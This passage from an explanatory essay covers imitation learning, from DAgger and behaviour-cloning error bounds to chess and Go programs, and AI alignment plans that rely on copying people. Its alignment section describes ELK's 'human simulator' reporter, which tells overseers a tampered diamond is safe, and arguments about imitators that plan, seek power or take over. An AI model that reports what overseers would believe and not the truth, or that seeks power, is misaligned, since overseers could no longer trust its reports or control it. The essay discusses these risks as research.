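Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the brittleness a mathematical form. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step can cost at most 1, for example because the plane is off course. In the situations the expert visits, the copy chooses a different action from the expert at an average rate of e per step. The copy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

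e·T².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If it grew only as e·T, it would be 0.1.

The difference depends on whether the copy can recover from a mistake. Over 100 steps with a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each, a copy that returns to the route after one step spends an average of 0.1 steps off course. If the copy never returns, one early mistake can spoil the whole flight. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. The risk still averages 0.001 per step, but each mistake puts the plane off course for all 100 steps, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps off course. If the risk is the same at every step, the average without recovery is about 4.9. That is about half the bound, but it still grows roughly with the square of T as long as mistakes are rare.

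The expert does not cause this problem. A skilful pilot who seldom strays from the route leaves few examples of how to return to it, so their record can be less useful in this respect than that of a pilot who often strays and corrects the error. However, a system trained on the second pilot may also learn to stray.

### Asking the expert again

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a solution called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with an ordinary copy trained on the expert's recordings. The researchers then

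1. let the copy attempt the task and record the situations it gets into,
2. ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations,
3. add her answers to the training data and train a new copy on all of it,

and repeat the cycle. A copy that drifts to the left of the runway will therefore soon have examples of what the expert does there.

The error rate e can now be measured in the situations the copy encounters, not just the expert's. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most u, the copy's extra loss is roughly u·e·T. With the same e and T and a u of 5, this is 0.5. If a mistake is irreversible, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

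DAgger needs an expert who is available and willing to answer many more questions, and a safe place for a half-trained copy to make mistakes. The questions are also unusual, since a pilot has to say how she would move the stick in a plane she isn't flying.

Asking the expert for new answers corrects errors that the copying added, but not the expert's own. If a pilot always banks too steeply, she will also recommend banking too steeply in situations that the original recordings never covered, so the copy may get lost less often but repeat her error more widely.

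Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised the case against ordinary copying. The formula e·T² makes long tasks look especially dangerous because it holds e fixed as T grows, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples, which can lower e. They studied copies that use the same rule at every step and are trained with the negative logarithm loss, −ln π(a|s). They showed that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that such a copy departs from her at least once in a run need not increase with the run's length.

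If that chance is 10%, the extra cost is at most about 10 for a run of 100 steps and 20 for a run of 200, whereas e·T² with e fixed at 0.001 would give 40 for the longer run. If the total cost of a run is capped, because the run either succeeds or fails, the bound doesn't grow with length. They also showed that without further assumptions, even questioning the expert during training can't guarantee a better result.

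Their result requires a copy that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which the early decision trees probably couldn't do. Bratko points out that an operator's next action depends on her current goal and on what has just happened, while the trees usually received only the current state of the machine. Two moments that looked identical in the data could therefore call for different actions. More recordings of the same kind would not have removed this problem, but questioning the expert might still have helped.

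### Repairing flawed recordings

DAgger and ordinary behavioural cloning both treat the expert's answers as correct. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) instead try to find and repair faults in the recorded demonstrations, without consulting the expert or letting the imitating system practise.

One method compares recorded situations and actions with others like them and treats the most unusual half of each as doubtful. It then trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, on the situation-action pairs in which neither part is doubtful. One model reconstructs a doubtful action from the situation in which it occurred, and the other reconstructs a doubtful situation from the action. The method discards pairs in which both parts are doubtful.

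The researchers tested this on simulated robots, using demonstrations recorded from trained programs and then adding faults to the recordings. In the main test, a robot arm had to pick up an object, and each recorded situation and action had a 20% chance of being corrupted. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

| Fault added to the recordings | Trained on the faulty recordings | Trained on the repaired recordings |
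|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly small (Gaussian) | 44% | 91% |
| Random, evenly spread (uniform) | 75% | 72% |
| Gaussian, shifted in one direction | 9% | 76% |
| Uniform, shifted in one direction | 0% | 36% |

The method corrected many of the shifted recordings, but this doesn't show that it can correct an expert's bias. The shift affected only a fifth of the recorded values, and the rest still showed the right behaviour. If a person always gripped the object badly, the bad grip would be the normal case, and the method would have nothing better to compare it with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to correct accurate recordings of poor demonstrations.

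This method requires the additional information that most of the data are sound. The researchers assumed that at least half were, and the success rate was 91%. It fell to 54% when the method treated nine tenths of the data as sound, which let in more of the faults, and to 33% when it treated only two fifths as sound, which left too few examples.

Repairing the data also worked much better than giving its unusual parts less weight. One rival method took the second approach, much like the data-cleaning method that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe. Five copies trained with that method and working together succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 51% for five ordinary copies and 92% for five copies trained on repaired data.

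### Surpassing the demonstrator

A system that practises the task can discover actions the demonstrator never took. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six Atari games. The demonstrator was again a trained program. The learner received only a tenth of a recording that ended when the demonstrator first lost a life, and it had no access to the game's score during training.

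Instead, the learner earned three rewards: one for playing in a way that a second network couldn't distinguish from the demonstration, one for reaching situations whose outcomes a model trained on the demonstration predicted badly, and one for visiting situations unlike those in its other recent play. The last two rewards encouraged it to explore beyond what the demonstrator had shown.

The learner outscored the demonstrator in all six games and averaged 5.33 times its score. The margin ranged from about 13% in *StarGunner* to more than elevenfold in *Qbert*, and scores varied widely between training runs. The reward for resembling the demonstrator contributed little. Without it, the learner still beat the demonstrator in five games and averaged 4.71 times its score. A method that used only an imitation reward beat the demonstrator in one game and averaged 0.37 times its score.

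So the system surpassed the demonstrator mostly by exploring, and the demonstrator's mistakes limited it less because it didn't rely on imitation alone. This required an environment where it could fail repeatedly without serious consequences and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a task where seeking out new situations tends to raise the score. Many video games reward players for getting further, but the method's advantage over competing methods was smaller in simulated movement tasks. In routine flying, where one good landing looks much like the next, a reward for novelty could teach a system that imitates a pilot to make mistakes the pilot never made.

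## Plans to make AI safe by imitating people, from 2015

A system that explores can do better than its demonstrator, but it can also do things the demonstrator would never do. That risk worries AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. A very capable system that searches for the best way to reach a goal might find one that harms people. Some researchers therefore proposed systems that only imitate. A faithful copy of a decent person should do nothing that the person would not do.

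Paul Christiano examined this idea in a series of blog posts. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, he described a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Such a system won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning already worked this way, since translation systems copied human translators and object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the images.

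He nevertheless concluded that the plan was seriously flawed, because a machine usually can't match a person exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because failure matches what the person does in 5% of trials and a slow success never does. The negative logarithm loss gives the same result. If the robot has almost no chance of stacking the blocks quickly, it minimises its loss by putting all the remaining probability on failure, because the recordings contain no slow successes.

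Pruning made Sammut's autopilots smoother by removing the pilots' rare actions. The block-stacking robot can reproduce only the rare action, so a 5% error rate becomes 100%.

### Copies of alignment researchers

In 2019, alignment researchers discussed a more ambitious plan online. A group of people would sit in a house with a computer, look at images and videos, and type responses. A system would learn to predict their keystrokes. Once its predictions were good enough, the developers would stop training it and run many copies of it, much faster than people can think. The hope was that these copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

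One objection was that dangerous AI might arrive before such copies do, because it may need only a rough model of people, while a safe copy needs an accurate one. A system that learns to predict keystrokes also has no obvious way to focus on a person's values and reasoning, so it would use part of its capacity to learn their biases and careless mistakes.

A related plan is to copy alignment researchers and have the copies work out how to make AI safe. The argument for it is simple: the copies should do no worse than the researchers would have done, and they could do many years of work in a short time. Ideally, the developers would simulate the researchers in a stable environment for a long stretch of simulated time. In one version, a simulated researcher wakes up on the same day over and over, with notes on all her earlier work but no memory of it. (Whether a copy could learn over such a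 period as a person does is a separate question.)

An easier version is to ask a language model to write what a particular researcher will publish in 2050. This is riskier, because the model has to predict both the researcher and the world of 2050. If it predicts that a hostile AI will have taken over by then, it may produce what that AI would write in the researcher's name. Asking for next year's work is safer, but that work will probably contain fewer new ideas.

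Even a perfect simulation of the researcher would reach only the conclusions she would have reached. If she is wrongly convinced that a certain test always detects deception in AI systems, all her copies will start out convinced of it too.

### Why more copies don't remove a bias

Suppose the copies have to estimate a number, such as how many months of testing a new system needs. Each copy's answer differs from the truth by a consistent error b, which all the copies share, and a random error with standard deviation s, which is separate for each copy. Averaging n answers leaves b unchanged but divides the variance of the random part by n. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

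b² + s²/n.

With b = 2 and s = 4, the results are:

| Number of copies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| 10 | 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 |
| 100 | 4 + 0.16 = 4.16 |
| 10,000 | 4 + 0.0016 = 4.0016 |

The error never falls below 4, however many copies there are. The first hundred copies remove nearly all of the random error.

Using more copies can also make the group badly overconfident. The average of 100 copies has a standard error of only 0.4, so repeating the exercise would give nearly the same answer each time. Someone who mistook that consistency for accuracy would be very confident in an answer that is typically five standard errors from the truth.

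Research involves more than averaging, though, and for some tasks extra copies help a lot. If each copy has a 2% chance of finding a certain proof, the chance that at least one of 100 copies finds it is about 87%, and a computer can check the proof. But if the researcher has a blind spot that leaves every copy with no chance of finding it, more copies don't help. And without an independent check, the copies have to judge each other's ideas, and they may all reject the right one for the same bad reason.

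### Mixed teams, checks and small steps

One reply is to copy several different researchers. In the formula, b then becomes the average of their biases. If one researcher's bias is +2 and another's is −2, fifty copies of each have a mean squared error of 0.16. If the biases are +2 and +1, the error is 1.5² + 0.16, or 2.41. A mixed team therefore helps more when its members make different mistakes. Goldberg's 29 psychologists made many of the same mistakes, and alignment researchers who read the same papers and work in the same few organisations may too.

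Another reply is to keep consulting the real person. Under one proposal from the 2019 discussion, the system would call her in whenever it expected to learn a lot from her answer. Like DAgger, this corrects a copy that has drifted away from her, but not the errors she would make herself. It can correct some of those errors if she has more time or information than the copy had, since she may notice in a week what she would miss in an hour. Consulting her is also awkward in practice, because she would have to read the copy's recent work to find out what it was trying to do. Afterwards she would remember the episode, and the copy would have to guess what she remembered.

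Christiano's later proposals relied less on imitating people's long-range plans. The system would imitate how people handle small questions, and would break a hard question into simpler ones until each was easy. Small steps are easier to copy accurately, and other people can check them. A bias can still affect how the question is divided. If nobody thinks to ask whether an AI could fool the safety test, the conclusion may be wrong even when every small answer is correct.

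### Mistakes and preferences look the same

If developers knew the size of b, they could subtract it. But recordings show only the researcher's answers, not how far they were from the truth. Later measurements may reveal that difference for a factual question, but the problem is harder for decisions that also depend on what a person wants.

Exact imitation fails in cases like the block-stacking robot, so Christiano suggested falling back on a system that maximises something, such as a rater's score or the person's own goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer those goals from the person's behaviour, so that a machine can pursue them more competently than the person does. It usually relies on the assumption that people choose the best action, apart from random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017)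 examines what happens without that assumption.

They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to what she wants. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π.

An observer can learn a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, but can't see her reward function or the planner that turns it into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. More observation doesn't help, since their proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

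Consider the physicist who rejects a correct theory. The natural explanation is that she wants to find the truth but is biased towards familiar ideas. Three stranger explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

- She wants nothing at all, and her behaviour is a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always chooses the worst available action.

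Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both p and R. In any reasonable programming language, the three strange explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour. The natural explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their preferences would have to state the size of this effect, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. (That the natural explanation is more complex is a conjecture, which they support with arguments but do not prove.)

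Even if an observer somehow found the natural explanation of the physicist's behavior, reversing both her goal and her skill at pursuing it would give another explanation that is about equally simple. In the reversed version, she wants to avoid the truth and is bad at avoiding it. A machine that used this version to help her would work against everything she cares about.

People often agree about which of each other's actions are mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a small set of them into AI systems. Asking the physicist which of her actions were mistakes doesn't remove the need for these assumptions. Her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Rambachan's test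 for bail judges also relies on such an assumption, because Rambachan gives each judge the benefit of the doubt about her goals.

An AI that simply imitates a person reproduces both her goals and her mistakes, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them. Distinguishing them becomes a problem when developers want the AI to keep her goals but not her mistakes.

### The human simulator

An AI that imitates people can also repeat their errors when it already contains better information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera there will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. But some sequences might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the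 diamond after it is gone. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the AI must in some form represent what happened.

The developers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could result:

- A direct translator takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the AI tracks what is at every position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
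- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the simple cases. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Human mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and make 10 typically human mistakes. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990, so training pushes the system towards the simulator. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues still see no guarantee that training will find the translator.

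Developers can hope that most systems that imitate people will make fewer errors when they are better informed, but a human simulator would repeat the human error however well informed the rest of the system was. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for solving this problem. One is to compare the reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour, since a human simulator must do much of the same computation. But an honest reporter also needs some model of human concepts to answer in terms people understand, so resemblance alone might not distinguish it from a human simulator.

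### A safe copy can still be wrong

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against the charge that a very advanced imitator might cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would let everyone die. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's.

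Much of their paper answers opposing arguments. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, had argued that because people plan, a system that imitates their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but perhaps not in quite the same way. For example, a person might look only a few years ahead, while the system that imitates her learns to plan without that limit. This could lead it to seek power as a means to almost any goal.

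Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to account for all its data, and nobody in the data pursued a goal by first taking over the world. A model that treated people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few would be oddly complicated. Their reply is more convincing for a fully trained system than for a partly trained one, since a neural network might learn to plan before it learned the human limits on planning. Krueger expresses considerable uncertainty in the post and allows that small errors of imitation may be harmless.

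Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, doubts that a system trained to predict human text will resemble a human at all. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting the next word of everything on the internet is harder than being a person. Someone who writes that 8,633 is 89 × 97 only had to multiply two numbers, but a system that sees 8,633 and has to predict 89 and 97 must find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Accurate imitation might therefore require abilities that the people being imitated lack, and a way of thinking unlike theirs.

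Cohen and Hutter answer his related argument that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planning routine that might pursue its own ends. They respond that the routine would only compute what a person would plan, and that nothing inside the system would carry out a dangerous plan of its own. In their view, the system would use its abilities only for prediction, even if those abilities exceed a person's.

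None of this concerns whether the copy's answers are correct. A perfect copy of the physicist would be safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense but would still reject the correct theory. Their argument relies on the copy being hard to distinguish from her, and reproducing her errors makes it harder.

For most uses, safety and correctness are separate questions, but in the plan to copy alignment researchers, safety can depend on whether the researchers are right. If a researcher wrongly believes that a powerful new system is safe, her copies will recommend building it. That system could harm people even though the copies aren't trying to. Cohen and Hutter's argument also covers only systems that imitate. If developers later train a copy on outcomes, or let it keep learning by itself, they can't assume that it will still behave like the person.

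### LawZero's predictor

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero proposes training a system to estimate what is true instead of what people would say. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen (2026), worry that systems that imitate human text may acquire human drives such as self-preservation. They call their predictor "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for how its predictions affect the world.

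Before training, a program would sort the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", which records what a source claimed and when. For example, the record "In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would be true even though the claim is false.

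For each such claim, the system also has to estimate the probability that a separate statement, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", is true. It uses all the evidence, including who made the claim and how well the statement fits the measurements. A user can then ask two questions that an ordinary copy doesn't separate: whether the physicist would call the theory false, and whether the theory is false. The predictor might answer 95% to the first and 2% to the second. Scientific theories are also recorded in the data as claims, so the predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus.

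How well this works depends on how accurately the system models people's errors. Suppose physicists call a new theory false 90% of the time when it is false, but also 60% of the time when it is true, because they resist new ideas. If the theory starts with even odds, one physicist's rejection raises the probability that it is false to 60%. Ten independent rejections raise it to about 98%. But if all ten physicists are repeating what one teacher told them, their rejections count as one and the probability stays at 60%. Suppose an experiment then produces a result that is 100 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. A predictor that treated the ten rejections as independent would give the theory a probability of about 63%, while one that counted them as a single rejection would give it more than 98%.

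Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of a claim to be a good explanation of what people say, because one fact can account for statements from many sources. But when everyone makes the same error, the possibility that they all learned it from the same textbook explains their statements equally well. Direct measurements can distinguish between the two explanations, but many subjects have few of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their expectation needs testing, and say that the predictor should express uncertainty or decline to answer where the evidence is weak. They offer no guarantee that it would reach the truth on moral questions.

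The sorting could also let errors in. Bengio and colleagues give the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact. Someone who compiled such a dataset in 1500 might have listed the Sun orbiting the Earth as an observation, and the predictor would have treated it as true. They expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality. However, they specify only what the sorting program must achieve and have not yet built one.

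The design also reduces the human simulator problem without removing it. The predictor must state its reasoning as explicit claims and give each one a probability, and its training penalises inconsistent claims. That makes it harder to give a false answer with a plausible justification. Bengio and colleagues concede that the system could still contain information that it can't put into words and that might never reach its answers.

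They call a predictor "honest" if it reports its best estimate without trying to influence anyone, so an honest predictor can still be mistaken. Their safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also assumes that developers train the predictor from scratch rather than starting with an existing language model. As a first test, they suggest fine-tuning an existing model on sorted data with their training objective, to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely.

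## Programs trained on human games of Go and chess, from 2016

Mistakes are easy to check for in board games, whereas it would be hard to check whether a copied alignment researcher's conclusions were right. Every game has a result, and a strong chess program, called an engine, can estimate how much each move changed a player's chances of winning. Websites hold millions of games by players at every skill level. Researchers can therefore see which of a player's mistakes a copy repeats and which it avoids.

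### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, at Go in March 2016. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained the early versions to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had them play against themselves and learn from the results.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. Given a position, a neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual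 results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Training uses the same negative-logarithm loss for the moves as behavioural cloning does, but the network imitates the search instead of a human expert.

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games. In tests on professional games, the human-trained network predicted both the moves and the winners better than the self-taught one. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

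After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Part of that margin came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design, so the score overstates the harm from using human data. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and learning method but also used human games and some hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting with human data doesn't stop a program from surpassing people if it also learns from the outcomes of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. The match doesn't show whether the human games or the hand-made features held Master back.

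AlphaGo Zero also discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured previously unknown variations. Human players learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training.

### Maia and ordinary players' mistakes

Chess engines surpassed the best human players by 2005. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted a program that would play like ordinary people and make their mistakes. They used games from the website Lichess, which rates each player. The average rating is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

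Limiting how many moves ahead the chess engine Stockfish can look weakens it, but the limited versions chose the same move as the human player only 33–41% of the time. The versions that looked furthest ahead best predicted most players, even fairly weak ones. A weakened engine may lose as often as a person does, but it makes different mistakes.

Their own program, Maia, uses a network based on that of AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. They left out the search because looking ahead made the program 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. The best version predicted 52.9% of moves correctly, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on.

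To study mistakes, the researchers had Stockfish estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, and counted a drop of at least 10 percentage points as a blunder. Maia was worse at predicting blunders than good moves. A good move is often obvious, while there are usually many ways to go wrong. Maia still predicted blunders better than Leela, an open-source engine that learns from self-play.

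They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, without predicting the move. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would have been right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Another network predicted, for common positions, whether more than a tenth of the players who faced the position had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time on a test that was also evenly split.

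In some positions, many different people make the same mistake. But even a blunder that a fifth of players make is a minority choice, so a program can avoid it by sampling its moves at a low temperature.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for particular human biases in Maia's play by comparing its moves with Leela's. Maia preferred captures and checks, as people do, and was less likely to move pieces near the edges of the board. But it didn't show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. In this test Maia and Leela played as a team, which may have led Maia into positions unlike those in its training data.

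### Copies of individual players

Each version of Maia copies a whole class of players. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia on individual players instead. Their main test used 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games. They trained each copy on 80% of a player's games and tested it on that player's other games. On average, the copies predicted the players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia.

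They also tried the method on people who had played less. The table shows how often each model predicted the player's move.

| Games the player had played | General Maia nearest in rating | Personal copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal copy trained on 1,000 games was worse than the general model. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the copy learned accidental features of a small sample. Most experts leave far fewer than 5,000 records of the same kind of decision.

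The personal copies predicted moves of every quality, including serious blunders, more accurately than general Maia did. They had therefore learned some mistakes that were more typical of one player than of others at the same level.

An identification test supports this. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran every copy on them, and picked the copy that predicted the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time. When they used only the player's blunders, the figure rose to 98.9%. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time. A simpler method, which used only how much each move worsened the player's position, was right at most 1.4% of the time. Players evidently differ much more in which mistakes they make than in how large those mistakes are.

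Some of this success comes from the opening, where people repeat the same moves from game to game. When the researchers ignored the first 15 moves by each side, they identified the player from 100 games only 55% of the time. Repeated mistakes in the opening may also have improved the results of the blunder test. But 55% is far above chance, and after those opening moves almost every position was new to the copy.

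In preliminary attempts, the method didn't produce the same gains for grandmasters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the strongest players choose near-perfect moves so often that an ordinary engine already predicts them well, so a model of the individual player adds less.

Later models need less data. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with a single model and predicts human moves better than the original Maia, especially when those moves are mistakes. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extends it to individual players, in a system called Maia4All. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia4All can adapt to a new player from as few as 20 games. It first matches the player to "prototype" players, each with about 2,500 games. Twenty games contain few examples of any particular blunder, so the adapted model presumably takes many of its mistakes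 from the prototypes, and may make some that the real player wouldn't.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* also criticises the usual measure of success, the share of moves predicted correctly, because it ignores the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose a player finds the right move in a certain position 70% of the time and blunders the other 30%. A copy that always plays the right move matches her 70% of the time. A copy that blunders as often as she does is more faithful but scores lower, matching her only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to whether a copy reproduces a player's habitual mistakes than to whether it reproduces her occasional ones.

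### Why plain sampling can't beat the best expert

Maia's developers wanted it to make human mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model trained in much the same way could play better than every player in its training data.

Suppose k experts each contribute an equal share of the answers to every question. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A copy that fits the pooled data perfectly gives that answer with probability

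[f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] ÷ k.

At T = 1, using this copy is like choosing one of the experts at random for each question and giving her answer. If the experts' average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the copy's average score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k.

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. A copy trained on three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 will score 60, however much data they supply.

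Lowering the temperature can change this result. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model achieves transcendence at a low enough temperature if and only if always giving the pool's most likely answer would beat the best expert.

They give two cases in which this works. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. For example, a chess player might face a position with 20 legal moves, only one of them best, and pick a move at random 90% of the time. She plays the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20, or 14.5%, and each other move 4.5% of the time. The best move is still her most common choice, so a perfect copy of her almost always plays it near T = 0.

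In the other case, the pool is made up of specialists. Suppose ten players each play one type of position perfectly and move at random in the other nine. In any position, one player chooses the best move and nine guess, so the pooled probability of the best move is again 14.5%, against 4.5% for each other move. A copy near T = 0 therefore plays perfectly in all ten types of position.

In both cases the mistakes are completely random, whereas real experts often make the same ones. Suppose five experts answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each of them always gives the same answer to the same question, and is right on 60% of the list. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right on a given question is

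10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

A model that imitates the pool of five experts gives the majority's answer at temperatures near 0 and is right 68% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it is right 60% of the time. With 101 such experts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all five experts make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If they make the same mistakes on half the questions and independent mistakes on the other half, the majority is right 64% of the time.

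If each expert is right on only 40% of the questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right on 32%.

### The ChessFormer experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models called ChessFormers on Lichess games written out as text. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The training text included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

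At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere in the paper the figure for the first model is nearer 1450. These two models surpassed their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature.

The researchers examined the first model more closely in 100 games against the weakest Stockfish. They compared its moves with the best moves that full-strength Stockfish found.

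| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Even at the lowest temperature, the model missed the best move about 70% of the time. Its improvement came mainly from fairly few positions where lowering the temperature made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably well until one blunder at a critical moment, and that the rest of the pool can outvote blunders that only one player makes.

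They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes additional random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If the stronger player knows things that nobody rated 1500 knows, combining the weaker players' moves won't supply that knowledge.

To check this explanation, the researchers measured how varied people's moves were in common positions. Moves varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least in the data from players rated up to 1500, which fits the explanation. But common positions occur mostly near the beginning and end of games, and the comparison covered only three models. Variety is also an imperfect measure, because better players agree more often partly because they are right more often, which doesn't show that they make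 the same mistakes when they are wrong. Having to keep track of the board from a list of moves may also have limited the models.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "denoising", or removing errors, and say that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't devise. Outside chess, they found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

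### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes denoising from selection and generalization, two other ways a copy can surpass the people it learned from.

The researchers studied all three with simulated experts, who wrote short paragraphs of facts about an invented world. Because the names were fictional, the language models could not have learned the facts earlier. To test denoising, the researchers gave each expert the correct version of a certain share of the facts and a false version of the rest. They made each false version by replacing one name in the fact with another of the same type, such as one country with another.

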